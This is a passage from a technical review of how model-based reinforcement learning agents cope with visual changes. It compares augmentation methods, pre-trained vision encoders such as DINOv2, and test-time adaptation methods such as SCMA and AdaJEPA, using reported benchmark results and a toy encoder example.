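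$$\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q^w)\,\|\,p^m] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}[q^m\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(q^w)],$$

with DreamerV3's original weights and floor. The first trains the dynamics model to predict the codes that the weakly augmented image would produce. The second moves the codes for a blended image towards those same codes. Unlike the DreamerV3 term it replaces, it no longer pulls the encoder towards codes that are easy to predict. An encoder-level loss like the one in the TD-MPC2 version acts on the image features before they enter the memory.

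The decoder is also trained to reconstruct the weakly augmented image, even when the encoder received the blended one. Encoding the overlaid photograph therefore no longer lowers the reconstruction loss, much as encoding a background video doesn't help when the target is a segmentation image with a black background. Park and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so the new decoder target could explain some of the improvement.

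The DreamerV3 version's returns under shift rose on all six Control Suite tasks, and on five of them it beat every other agent, including TD-MPC2 with VIGOR. On finger spinning, it improved from 268 to 458, but TD-MPC2 with VIGOR reached 809. Without that task, the DreamerV3 version would average 830 on the Control Suite and the TD-MPC2 version 771.

On Robosuite, nearly all of the gain came from the door-opening task. Lifting scores fell by almost half, and peg-in-hole scores hardly changed. The augmentation also left clean returns noticeably lower at the end of training on cheetah running and door opening. The agent therefore opened the door less well in its original scene but much better in altered ones. Its Robosuite scores hardly fell from the easy to the extreme level, and it had the highest interquartile mean of any agent at the hard and extreme levels.

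VIGOR raised DreamerV3's mean return on the Control Suite by 133 points, about three-quarters of TD-MPC2's gain of 179. DreamerV3 doesn't plan at test time, so protecting a planner's rollouts can't explain its gain, which suggests that much of VIGOR's benefit doesn't depend on planning. VIGOR could still have helped DreamerV3's recurrent memory or improved the imagined experience used to train its actor.

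### Does the choice of augmentation matter?

Park and colleagues call VIGOR's robustness "augmentation-agnostic". When they replaced random overlay with random convolution or SRM's frequency masking on three Control Suite tasks, the agent still generalised well on average.

Park and colleagues' results by type of shift don't support such a broad claim. The convolution version did well when the colour of the background, light or body changed, but its performance dropped sharply under background video. They acknowledge that it fails on spatial and contextual changes. This drop is hard to see in the average because video is only one of the seven shifts.

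The same pattern appears in SVEA, which has no world model. Hansen and colleagues tested it with both augmentations on five Control Suite tasks, with new colours and with relatively easy video backgrounds. Averaging their returns over the tasks gives:

| Training | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak augmentation only | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 |

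The choice between overlay and convolution augmentation made almost no difference with new colours, but overlay scored 161 points higher with video backgrounds. On the two walker tasks with video backgrounds, convolution scored lower than weak augmentation alone (612 against 682 for walking, and 795 against 873 for standing).

Grooten and Vanschoren found that each augmentation helped robot policies most with the kind of change it resembled. For GR00T N1.5, random shifts of the image raised the success rate under new camera viewpoints from 39.4% to 58.8%, while overlay lowered it to 34.0%. For both models they tested, overlay helped most under sensor noise. Using both augmentations together worked less well than using the better one alone. They ran each setting only once, but the differences for camera viewpoints and noise are large.

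Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how closely augmentations resemble test corruptions for image classifiers. They represented each augmentation and corruption by the average change it caused in a trained network's features, then measured the distance from each corruption to the nearest sampled augmentation. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

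Augmentation can improve accuracy on a corruption left out of training if the augmented images resemble it. For example, superimposing shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur, and augmentations that did this improved accuracy on blurred images even though they included no blur. When Mintun and colleagues tested augmentation methods designed for robustness on new corruptions unlike those in the usual benchmark, the methods did significantly worse.

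VIGOR's training photographs and test videos come from different collections, but both add unrelated scenery to the image. Overlaying the photographs also changes colours and contrast across the whole frame, which may help explain VIGOR's good results with new lights and backgrounds. The small random shifts resemble the benchmark's small camera offsets. Neither augmentation resembles a camera rotation, and every agent Park and colleagues tested, including VIGOR, failed under rotations.

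Resemblance alone isn't enough, though. SimGRL, which also trains with random shifts and overlaid images, beats VIGOR under hard background video but has lower mean returns on both benchmarks. The two agents differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of VIGOR's losses, but it shows that the same kind of augmentation can give very different results.

Some researchers vary the augmentation to depend less on any one kind. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) picks overlay or convolution at random for each batch. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* chooses among four strong augmentations and reports that this works better than using only one. Mintun and colleagues found that a classifier could cope with a corruption even when only a small fraction of its training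 images resembled it, which gives some reason to think that varying the augmentation can help.

A fairer test of independence for VIGOR would measure how closely each augmentation resembles each of the seven shifts, then compare the returns on the least similar pairs. If the agent's robustness comes from the consistency losses, it should keep most of its return on those pairs too.

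## Do pre-trained vision encoders help?

Augmentation works best against changes that resemble the altered training images, so a developer has to guess what will change. A pre-trained encoder might make that guess unnecessary. DINOv2, one such encoder, learned from 142 million images that show objects in many kinds of light and against many backgrounds. It could therefore give nearly the same latent state for an object on a pale table and on a dark one, even if the agent has only worked at the pale one.

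Training the toy encoder $s + w(b-1)$ at a single brightness $b$ leaves the weight $w$ undetermined. Pre-training on images of many brightnesses could bring $w$ close to zero before the agent's first episode. But it could also leave $w$ large, because pre-training involves no task and brightness may be useful for describing images in general.

The experiments so far suggest that pre-trained encoders can help a lot when the scene changes in ways the agent never encountered in training, and little or not at all when its training included similar changes. The benefit also depends heavily on the encoder.

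### DreamerV3 with DINOv2 and CLIP

In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) replaced DreamerV3's convolutional encoder with small versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. They tested each encoder frozen, partially fine-tuned (only the last quarter of its layers trained) and fully fine-tuned. The learning rate for fine-tuned layers was a tenth of that for the rest of the agent. The baseline was a standard DreamerV3 encoder trained from scratch. They ran every version with three random seeds.

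In the first task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist picks up a household object and carries it to a marked position. The agents trained for a million steps on a light wood table, with 80% of the objects and positions. The easy test used the remaining objects and positions, and the hard test also changed the table to a darker wood.

The easy test lowered returns by only 4.7% on average across all the agents, and the baseline did better than the agents with pre-trained encoders. On the dark table, the baseline's normalised return fell by 106%. A random policy scores zero on this scale, so the baseline did worse than acting at random. The arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. The agents with fully fine-tuned encoders failed in the same way, but those with frozen or partially fine-tuned encoders kept a high return. The agent with partially fine-tuned DINOv2 had the smallest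 drop, at 28%.

The second task was driving on a four-lane highway among 40 other cars, in the CARLA simulator. The agents trained for 400,000 steps in bright, mostly sunny weather. The weaker shift brought cloud, fog and rain, and the stronger one added darkness. The baseline lost 79% of its return under the weaker shift and 87% under the stronger one, while frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%. Fully fine-tuned encoders coped with the weaker shift but collapsed under the stronger one. (Fog and darkness can hide other cars, so some of these losses may be unavoidable.)

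These differences are large, though three seeds per agent give only a rough idea of their size. The pre-trained encoders also had an advantage unrelated to pre-training, because their images were 224 × 224 pixels and the baseline's were 128 × 128. Resolution alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the fully fine-tuned encoders also received the larger images and still failed on the dark table.

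Pre-training did not make the agents learn faster. Jones and colleagues compared every pair of learning curves and found no statistically significant difference in either task.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

On the familiar table, agents performed better as more layers were fine-tuned, but in unfamiliar scenes they did best with fewer layers fine-tuned. Under the hardest shifts, partial fine-tuning gave the highest average return in three of the four combinations of encoder and task. The exception was DINOv2 in the driving task, where the frozen version did better.

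The toy encoder shows how fine-tuning on clean images can undo the benefit of pre-training. Its output is $s + wb + c$. If pre-training has produced the ideal values $w = c = 0$, but the rest of the agent works better with an output of $s + 1$, gradient descent on images with brightness $b = 1$ raises $w$ and $c$ equally until both reach 0.5. The encoder then outputs $s + 1$ on training images, but its output now depends on brightness. If the encoder is frozen instead, a later layer has to add the 1, and the encoder's output does not come to depend on brightness.

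To look for signs of such a change, Jones and colleagues plotted DreamerV3's codes for the original and dark tables in two dimensions. The two sets of codes formed clearly separate groups with the baseline encoder but overlapped with the frozen encoders. The overlap shrank as more layers were fine-tuned, though much of it remained after partial fine-tuning.

They also tested how much the encoders had retained from pre-training. They used each encoder's features to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, by comparing each photograph with its five nearest neighbours. Accuracy fell significantly after partial fine-tuning and was very poor after full fine-tuning. Across the agents, this accuracy correlated strongly with return under the hardest shift (r = 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the tabletop task). A measure of how well the encoder's attention outlines objects also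 correlated with that return, at about 0.8 in both tasks. Performance in the training conditions did not correlate positively with it (−0.22 and −0.50).

If these correlations cover only the six pre-trained versions, they are very uncertain. For a correlation of 0.8 among six points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98. Forgetting also can't be the whole explanation, because partial fine-tuning usually beat frozen encoders, which forget nothing. Jones and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning makes up for some forgetting by letting the encoder adapt to DreamerV3's own losses, which improved its reward predictions.

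CLIP's attention maps on the dark table showed that the frozen and partially fine-tuned versions attended strongly to the fork the arm had to pick up. The fully fine-tuned version's attention was more diffuse and fell more on the table. It may have learned to use the original wood grain as a cue, which would explain why the arm failed when the grain changed.

### Why the earlier study found no benefit

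These results seem to contradict *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where agents with frozen encoders mostly did worse than agents that learned their encoder from scratch. But the agents in that paper had already seen colours, sizes, objects and positions vary during training, and only the particular values in the test were new.

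An encoder trained from scratch on such varied images can learn what to ignore, as the toy encoder did once the brightness of its training images varied. Pre-training then adds little, and a frozen pre-trained encoder may still lack details that the reward depends on. If brightness never varies in the agent's own training, the agent can learn about it only from pre-training.

The tabletop task gives the best evidence for this explanation, because Jones and colleagues tested the same trained agents in both situations. As in the earlier study, the baseline did better on new objects and positions, both of which had varied during training. The ranking reversed when the table changed, which it had never done during training. Because this reversal happened within one study, differences in task, encoder or training between the two studies can't explain it.

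Fine-tuning doesn't explain this either. Jones and colleagues introduced fine-tuning to address the limits of frozen encoders, but their frozen encoders also held up much better than the baseline on the dark table.

The type of change may matter as well as its novelty. Jones and colleagues point out that convolutional networks naturally handle objects in new positions, which would favour the baseline in the easy test. Their scenes are also more realistic than the Control Suite, whose plain, brightly coloured bodies don't look much like the photographs most encoders learned from. A frozen encoder might therefore fail on a new Control Suite background even if the agent had trained on only one background, though neither study tested this.

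An experiment could separate these explanations by training DreamerV3 with and without DINOv2, on either one table or many, and testing all four agents on tables they hadn't seen. If novelty matters, DINOv2 should help a lot after training on one table but only a little after training on many. Repeating the experiment on the Control Suite would show whether the scene's realism matters too.

### Repainted houses

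TD-MPC2 also benefits from DINOv2 in at least one setting. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a bed or a fridge, in simulated houses. They trained each type of agent five times in each of five houses. They then changed how each house looked but kept its floor plan, object positions, goal and starting points the same. None of the visual properties they changed had varied during training.

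The table gives success rates under three conditions: in the training house, after changing everything except the surfaces of the walls, floors and ceilings, and after changing those surfaces too. PPO is the model-free algorithm described earlier. I-JEPA learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of images, and MAE learned by predicting the pixels of those parts.

| Agent | Training house | All but surfaces changed | Surfaces changed too |
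|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, encoder from scratch | 94% | 44% | 29% |
| PPO with frozen MAE | 92% | 58% | 25% |
| PPO with frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 64% | 37% |
| PPO with frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 80% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2, encoder from scratch | 99% | 79% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 96% | 83% |

Under the full change, DINOv2 adds 37 points for PPO and 32 for TD-MPC2, so it helps about as much with a world model as without one. This makes it less likely that model-based agents are inherently unable to use pre-trained features. The TD-MPC2 comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the DINOv2 version receives one larger image and the standard version receives three small frames.

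Pre-training alone isn't enough, however. The agent using MAE did slightly worse than PPO with no pre-training once the surfaces had changed. DINOv2 is a larger network than MAE and I-JEPA and learned from more images, so the comparison doesn't show which of its properties helped.

New surfaces remain a problem even for TD-MPC2 with DINOv2. In one of the five houses, its success rate after the full change was 38% to 50% across three evaluations. Some of this loss may come from missing landmarks. The goal never moved during training, so the agent could have learned to locate itself by the pattern on a wall, and repainting the wall would remove that information.

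Srivastava and colleagues name three untested differences that might explain why their results disagree with the 2024 study. The earlier agents trained on varied images, the earlier scenes looked less like indoor photographs, and the frozen features entered the agent through a single linear layer. The linear layer seems the least likely explanation, because Schneider and colleagues also tried several non-linear layers and found a negligible difference.

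### Removing the background from pre-trained features

A frozen encoder's features still include the background, because nothing in its training taught it to ignore the background. *JEPA-Bisim* examined the features of DINOv2 and two related encoders, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, on images of a simple maze. In all three, the direction in which the features varied most mainly encoded the background and layout. This helps explain why DINO-WM, which plans directly on DINOv2 features, lost 10% to 40% of its success when the maze's background changed.

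The proposed remedy is a small trainable layer on top of the frozen encoder. It compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. Let $y$ and $y'$ be its outputs for two images, and $a$ and $a'$ the actions that followed. Besides the usual prediction loss, training minimises

$$\big(\|y - y'\| - \gamma\,\|d(y,a) - d(y',a')\|\big)^2,$$

where $d$ is the dynamics model and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Two images should then have similar outputs if the model predicts similar next states for them. This is a form of bisimulation without rewards. A further term stops all the outputs from becoming identical, but it leaves the layer free to discard the direction dominated by the background.

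With either DINOv2 or iBOT and the added layer, the planner's average success rate didn't drop across five altered versions of the maze. With SimDINOv2 it fell by 3%, though that version solved only 40% of mazes before the changes. When the whole encoder was trained from scratch with the same loss functions, success fell by an average of 29.4%.

The last result fits the toy encoder, where a bisimulation loss on a single background also leaves $w$ undetermined. The pre-trained features probably helped because they already separated much of the background from the rest of the image, which the loss could not do. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but a gap of nearly 30 points is less likely to be.

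### Noise, blur and hidden objects

Two comparisons from 2026 test frozen encoders on damaged images of an unchanged scene. This problem differs from a new table or a repainted wall because noise or an obstruction can remove information the planner needs, whereas all the objects are still visible on a new table.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* compares four video encoders of similar size on two Meta-World tasks, opening a drawer and closing a door. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned to predict the latent states of hidden parts of videos. VideoMAEv2 learned to reconstruct the missing pixels, and VideoPrism learned mainly by matching videos with text. Each encoder had a dynamics model of the same design and the same planner, which followed intermediate goal images from an expert's demonstration. The success rates come from 60 attempts per condition:

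| Encoder | Clean | Noise | Snow | Missing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3% | 41.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 21.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| VideoPrism | 31.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 16.7% |

V-JEPA 2.1 clearly does best, but part of the gap between the encoders already exists on clean images. Averaged over the three kinds of damage, V-JEPA 2.1 keeps 47% of its success rate on clean images, V-JEPA 2 keeps 23% and VideoPrism keeps 21%. By this measure, V-JEPA 2 is hardly more robust than VideoPrism, although it is a much better encoder for these tasks when the images are clean.

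The averages also don't show how much success varied by task. With snow in the image, the agent using V-JEPA 2.1 closed the door in 28 of 30 attempts, and these were its only successes in that condition. It never opened the drawer, which requires a precise grip on the handle.

An encoder's stability is a poor measure of its usefulness. In a separate test on recognising actions, the researchers deleted half of the video in small blocks. VideoPrism's features barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but a classifier using them was right only 2.7% of the time. Accuracy was 46.1% with V-JEPA 2.1's features, even though they changed more. The overlapping codes in the tabletop study are therefore encouraging only because those agents also maintained their returns.

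*PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) takes a more direct approach and pre-trains on damaged images. The encoder receives a quarter of an image with altered colours, blur or noise. One predictor estimates the features of hidden patches in a differently damaged copy, and a second turns these estimates into the features of the clean image. The control, Simple I-JEPA, uses undamaged images and has no second predictor.

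They put PhiJEPA and five other frozen encoders into DINO-WM and tested them on Push-T. They blurred the starting image, covered the T-shaped block with a solid patch, or did both. The goal image stayed clean, and the planner carried out a single plan without looking again. Each success rate is an average over 150 attempts:

| Encoder | Clean | Moderate blur | Strong blur | Block covered | Covered, moderate blur |
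|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 67% | 70% | 53% | 28% | 22% |
| iBOT | 88% | 75% | 54% | 18% | 20% |
| LeJEPA | 86% | 57% | 3% | 29% | 12% |
| DSeq-JEPA | 82% | 65% | 18% | 28% | 7% |
| Simple I-JEPA | 77% | 49% | 6% | 33% | 11% |
| PhiJEPA | 80% | 81% | 40% | 33% | 33% |

PhiJEPA does best under moderate blur, which is within the range used in its pre-training. Under strong blur, which is outside that range, DINOv2 and iBOT do better. Augmentation showed the same pattern.

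None of the encoders does well when the block is covered. Yamada and Tsai reused PhiJEPA's predictors, which developers normally throw away after pre-training, to fill in the features of the covered patches. This raised success from 33% to 59% on sharp images and from 33% to 65% on moderately blurred ones. Simple I-JEPA's predictor did just as well on sharp images (63%) but reached only 25% on blurred ones, so pre-training on damaged images seems to help mainly when the visible part of the scene is also degraded. The method needs the locations of the covered patches as input, and a robot would have to get them some other way.

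Neither comparison shows how well these encoders would handle a new scene. Moderate blur didn't reduce DINOv2's success on Push-T, but in *JEPA-Bisim* a DINO-WM planner with a smaller DINOv2 lost 71% of its success on the same task after a large change of background colour. That planner had learned from only 1,000 samples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but tolerance of blur doesn't guarantee tolerance of a new background. Yamada and Tsai's closest test to a change of scene removed all colour from the starting image. PhiJEPA succeeded in 84% of attempts and Simple I-JEPA in 51%. However, PhiJEPA's pre-training included greyscale images, and the test didn't introduce unfamiliar colours.

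## Can the agent adapt after the image has changed?

Agents that keep learning in the altered scene often recover much of their lost performance, especially if they still receive rewards there. Without rewards, the gains are smaller and less reliable, and on at least one task the agent performed worse than if it had not adapted.

Augmentation and pre-training both have to cover a change before it happens. With a world model, the agent can also respond afterwards, by comparing the image or latent state it predicted with what the camera shows after it acts. The prediction error can serve as a training signal or as a warning, and it requires no labels or reward.

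### Cleaning the image

Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent alone and put a new network in front of it. Their method, SCMA, trains an early version of Dreamer on clean images for a million steps and then freezes both its world model and its policy. In the altered scene, a denoiser turns each camera image $x'_t$ into a cleaned image $\hat{x}_t$, and the policy acts on that. The denoiser learns by minimising

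$$-\ln p(\hat{x}_t \mid s_{\le t}, a_{<t}) \;-\; \ln q(x'_t \mid \hat{x}_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid s_{\le t}, a_{<t}),$$

where $s$ stands for the latent states that the frozen world model infers from the cleaned images.

The first term is low when the world model can redraw the cleaned image, which it does well only for images like those it trained on. That alone would allow the denoiser to output a perfect picture of some other walker, so the second term requires another network to recover the cluttered image from the cleaned one. The third compares the frozen reward model's prediction with the reward the agent actually received. (The full derivation also contains a KL term that compares the dynamics model's prediction with the inferred state. Zhou and colleagues dropped it because it made the cleaned images worse.)

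These are mean returns on five Control Suite tasks. PAD, the older method that updates a policy's encoder during deployment, doesn't use rewards.

| Method | Video backgrounds | New colours | A quarter of the image covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCMA | 841 | 906 | 895 |
| SCMA without rewards | 317 | 646 | 312 |
| PAD | 159 | 652 | 140 |

The second row, SCMA without rewards, is the fair comparison with PAD. Averaged over these three changes and a moving camera, it leads by only 432 to 413. The rewards matter most when the important object is small. With video backgrounds, removing the rewards lowered the return on catching a ball from 809 to 215, but on finger spinning only from 948 to 769. A denoiser that erases the ball changes few pixels, so the first two terms hardly penalise it.

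Adaptation took up to 400,000 steps in the altered scene, though far fewer were often enough. SCMA reached 90% of its final return after 10 episodes (about ten minutes) on the standing task, but needed 180 episodes (6.6 hours) on the ball-catching task. After adaptation, the extra computation is one pass through the denoiser per image.

Other agents can reuse the trained denoiser. One trained with Dreamer raised the return of SGQN, a model-free agent, from 276 to 519 on partly covered images, with no change to SGQN itself. The benefit was much smaller on recordings from a real robot arm, where SCMA removed between a tenth and a third of the extra error that new backgrounds and lighting caused in a network that predicts the robot's actions.

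### The wrong clean image

Zhou and colleagues also prove that minimizing their objective doesn't guarantee that the denoiser matches each altered image to the right clean one. They assume that the alteration never turns two different clean images into the same altered one. Suppose two clean images, A and B, are equally likely, and the alteration turns them into A′ and B′. A denoiser that maps A′ to B and B′ to A still produces clean images in the right proportions, and the altered images can still be recovered from them. This denoiser therefore minimizes the objective, and its outputs look like real clean images, but the agent always acts on the wrong image.

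With $K$ equally likely images, there are $K!$ such pairings, and only one is correct. Rewards can rule out some of the wrong ones. If A earns a reward and B doesn't, swapping them makes the reward predictions wrong.

In practice, the images come in sequences and the actions are known, so the movements in a faulty denoiser's output must also match the actions. This rules out many wrong pairings, but not all. For example, a denoiser that shows the toy agent one step too far to the right in every image still gets all its movements right, at least if the agent is equally likely to start anywhere on the line and never reaches an end.

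The proof's assumption fails when something covers part of the image, yet SCMA did well in that test, possibly because Dreamer's memory can retain information from earlier images. A change in the physics would be a more serious problem. The frozen world model describes the old physics, so the first term would push the cleaned images towards movements that no longer happen.

### Updating the model between plans

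SCMA changes the image to suit the model. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, change the model to suit the image. Their agent plans towards a goal image, as LeWM and DINO-WM do, and repeats this loop:

1. Plan with the current model and carry out the first five actions.
2. Encode the new camera image and compare it with the predicted latent state.
3. Take one gradient step on the average error over the last five transitions, then plan again.

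The error is a one-step version of TD-MPC2's latent consistency loss, with the target again held fixed. By default, AdaJEPA updates only the last layers of the encoder and dynamics model, and it returns to the original weights at the start of every episode. It needs no rewards, demonstrations or stored training data. It adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan, which is about an eighth of the planning time for the fastest planner tested and 1% or less for the slower ones.

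On Push-T, AdaJEPA clearly improved success when the images were noisy, blurred or dark. Success also rose when the pusher changed from blue to red, and in the plotted episode, the prediction error stayed lower with adaptation than without it. Gains were modest when the block or the target marker turned red. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on colour to tell the movable block from the fixed marker.

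*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) later tested AdaJEPA's objective on several Push-T recolourings. The objective raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points when only the dynamics model adapted and by 6.4 when the encoder adapted too. The larger gain from also adapting the encoder makes sense, because a visual shift introduces error through the encoder.

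Part of any gain from adaptation may be unrelated to the image shift. Mete and colleagues found that the same updates raised success on unaltered Push-T images by 0.7 to 14.8 points, depending on the model. If adaptation raises success by ten points on both noisy and unaltered images, noise still lowers success by as much as it did before.

In a maze experiment in *Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model succeeded 83% of the time on blurred images and 81% on sharp ones. Because blurring had not lowered success, adaptation changed almost nothing. Making the agent's joints fifty times more resistant to movement reduced success to 46%, and adapting with AdaJEPA raised it to between 52% and 59%.

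Their own method reached 66% in that test. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains about 100,000 new parameters to correct the dynamics model's inputs and outputs. Across 21 conditions, it achieved 95% of the best AdaJEPA version's performance while adapting 97–99% fewer parameters.

### What the prediction error misses

The toy encoder, $s + w(b-1)$, shows why a new colour can be harder to adapt to than noise. With $w = 0.5$ and the background brightness $b$ raised to 3, every latent state is 1 too high, but the consistency loss is still zero. AdaJEPA's gradient is also zero, so the encoder stays wrong however long the agent adapts.

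If the brightness varies at random from image to image, the prediction error becomes $w(b_t - b_{t+1})$. Because the loss holds the target fixed, its average gradient with respect to $w$ is $2w\,\mathrm{Var}(b)$, and each update tends to move $w$ towards zero. The model can therefore learn to ignore flicker, but it gets no such training signal from a background that has changed but doesn't vary between images.

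This can't be the whole explanation, because AdaJEPA also worked on blurred and darkened images, which don't necessarily flicker. Blur and darkness may make movements look smaller. If darkening the image made the encoder output $0.8s$, a move of 1 would change the latent state by only 0.8, and the loss would reflect the difference.

The choice of goal image can also hide a constant error. If someone photographs the goal at position 5 against the same bright background, the photo encodes as 6, and the toy agent stops in the right place. Soni and colleagues altered the goal images in the same way as the camera images, so a constant error could have cancelled out in their appearance tests. It wouldn't cancel out for a robot whose goal photo was taken before the room was repainted.

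An agent can predict well and still plan badly, because it learns only the results of the actions it took. It may predict all of those accurately and still be wrong about the one push that would have reached the goal. Mete and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss, the average distance from the goal at the end of the planner's candidate rollouts (the planner's cost can also take earlier steps into account). Minimising the added term makes the model optimistic, so untried plans look better than they did. If the optimism is misplaced, the agent tries the plan, fails, and the outcome then counts towards the prediction error.

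On the recoloured Push-T scenes, this raised the gains from 2.7 to 17.1 points and from 6.4 to 16.8 points. But in a two-room navigation task with corrupted images, both objectives made the agent less successful than the frozen model, so adaptation can reduce success even when each update is small.

### Removing objects that warp

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses bad predictions to find out which objects to remove. In its experiments, a robot arm has to move a green pepper into a pan in a toy kitchen. An imitation policy proposes plans, DINO-WM predicts the resulting images, and GPT-4o picks a plan based on those images. When the researchers put an unfamiliar box, kettle or pressure pot on the table, it was often distorted or missing in the predicted video. In some rollouts the pepper vanished too, or a failed grasp appeared to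 succeed.

The method, ReOI, first rolls out a familiar plan and has GPT-4o compare the first predicted frame with the fifth. Objects that have disappeared or warped count as distractors. Other models cut them out of the camera image and fill in the gaps, and DINO-WM predicts the outcome of each plan from the cleaned image. ReOI then pastes the objects back into the predicted frames at their original depth, because the arm might still hit a pot that is irrelevant to the recipe.

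| Method | Successes in 10 trials | Collisions in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 2 | 4 |
| Rejecting untrusted predictions | 0 | 1 |
| ReOI | 7 | 1 |

The improvement is large, but its size is uncertain because there were only ten trials. Refusing to act on unfamiliar images prevented most collisions, but it also prevented every success.

ReOI keeps the dynamics model frozen, but Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on 80 test-kitchen recordings that included distractors. Each decision requires an extra rollout and several calls to large vision models, which suits a robot choosing among a few long plans better than one that replans many times a second. ReOI handles only distractors that don't move, and it can't correct for a new wall colour or a dim lamp because there is no object to cut out. It would also miss an unfamiliar object that stays intact in the predicted video but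 shifts the rest of the latent state.

### Rejecting surprising images

An agent can also ignore a bad image and rely on its prediction. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measure surprise in DreamerV3 as the KL divergence between its posterior and its prior, which DreamerV3 already computes in training. For a car with several sensors, their method searches for a combination with low surprise and ignores the other sensors. The agent has to train with randomly missing sensors, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising. At least one sensor stayed intact in every test.

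An agent with only one camera cannot switch to another, so it checks each image by resetting a copy of its memory, encoding the image and trying to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries a denoised version of the image. If that fails too, it acts on the predicted latent state until an acceptable image arrives. This procedure changes no weights and uses no training data from the altered scene, but it requires some extra encoding and decoding for each image.

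In simulated four-lane driving with glare, jitter, colour fringes or noise, rejecting images above the threshold and using the model's predictions instead scored higher than plain DreamerV3, a median filter and HRSSM. For every method, corrupting more of the frames did more harm than corrupting each frame more severely, which is a bad sign for lasting changes. If someone repaints the road, every image may exceed the threshold, and the car would have to drive on its predictions alone as they become less accurate. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a policy could respond to rejected images cautiously, such as by pulling over.

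### Learning from pairs of images

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, avoid SCMA's ambiguity by training on paired images. They add artificial corruptions such as rain, blur and noise to clean images, then train a network called ACO-MoE to recover the originals. Each corrupted image has a known clean partner, so swapping A and B would raise the loss. The method updates nothing after deployment, despite the word "adaptation" in the title.

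A small router picks one of nine repair networks for each image. That network outputs a repaired picture and a mask of the robot and its objects. Everything outside the mask becomes black. Removing the training on masks lowered returns by 27% to 84% on seven of eight tasks.

When the type of corruption kept switching during an episode, DreamerV3's mean return fell from 769 to 562, and ACO-MoE raised it to 730. Most of the gain came from a few tasks. ACO-MoE raised the return from 13 to 699 on cheetah running, but only from 483 to 489 on finger spinning, where the return on clean images was 543. On six kinds of corruption left out of its training, it still reached 70% to 97% of the clean mean return. It also worked with TD-MPC2 on Robosuite, where it beat FTR, a method that fine-tunes itself in the altered scene, on door opening and lifting.

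On a real arm controlled by the robot policy π0.5, ACO-MoE raised the number of successes in 40 attempts from 3 to 35 under strong motion blur, and from 0 to 33 in a dark room with added noise. These were deliberately hard cases. Rain, snow, haze, noise and compression barely affected π0.5's predicted actions in a separate comparison, even without repair.

In simulation, ACO-MoE takes about 20 milliseconds to repair each image, nearly nine times as long as DreamerV3 takes to choose an action. An optimised version on the robot repairs two camera images in 1.3 milliseconds, around 1% of the policy's computing time. The DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents had trained on masked images from the start, so this form of ACO-MoE can't simply be added to an agent that learned from full scenes. The robot version returns the whole picture. Like augmentation, ACO-MoE relies on the developer's guess about what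 might go wrong.

### New scenery or new physics?

Prediction error can reveal that something has changed. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) had a trained DreamerV3 predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what followed. The error rose when they increased the walker's gravity by 50%, when a sudden force pushed a simulated spacecraft off course, and when they hit a real drone with a broomstick.

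Using such an error as an alarm is harder. While a simulated arm picked up a ball normally, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5. It fell to 0.4 once the arm held the ball in place, then rose to about 1.0 when a fault was introduced in the elbow. Any threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have set off the alarm during the normal pickup. Some other changes didn't raise the average error above the noise.

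Domberg and Schildbach point out that the error doesn't show what caused it or whether it matters. Their tests mostly changed forces and mechanics, but an unfamiliar floor could produce the same rise in error, and the two need opposite responses. After a repaint, only the encoder needs correcting. If gravity changes, the dynamics model is wrong, and an agent that rejected its camera images as too surprising would discard accurate evidence in favour of bad predictions. AdaJEPA updates both the encoder and the dynamics model from a single error, which doesn't show which one is wrong.

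The single-camera check by Zollicoffer and colleagues avoids some of this confusion by resetting the memory, so that the error depends only on the image. A walker that falls under heavier gravity can therefore still look familiar. But the check doesn't distinguish a harmless repaint from a change that ruins the policy. On Push-T, even the full prediction error barely separated plans that worked from plans that failed.

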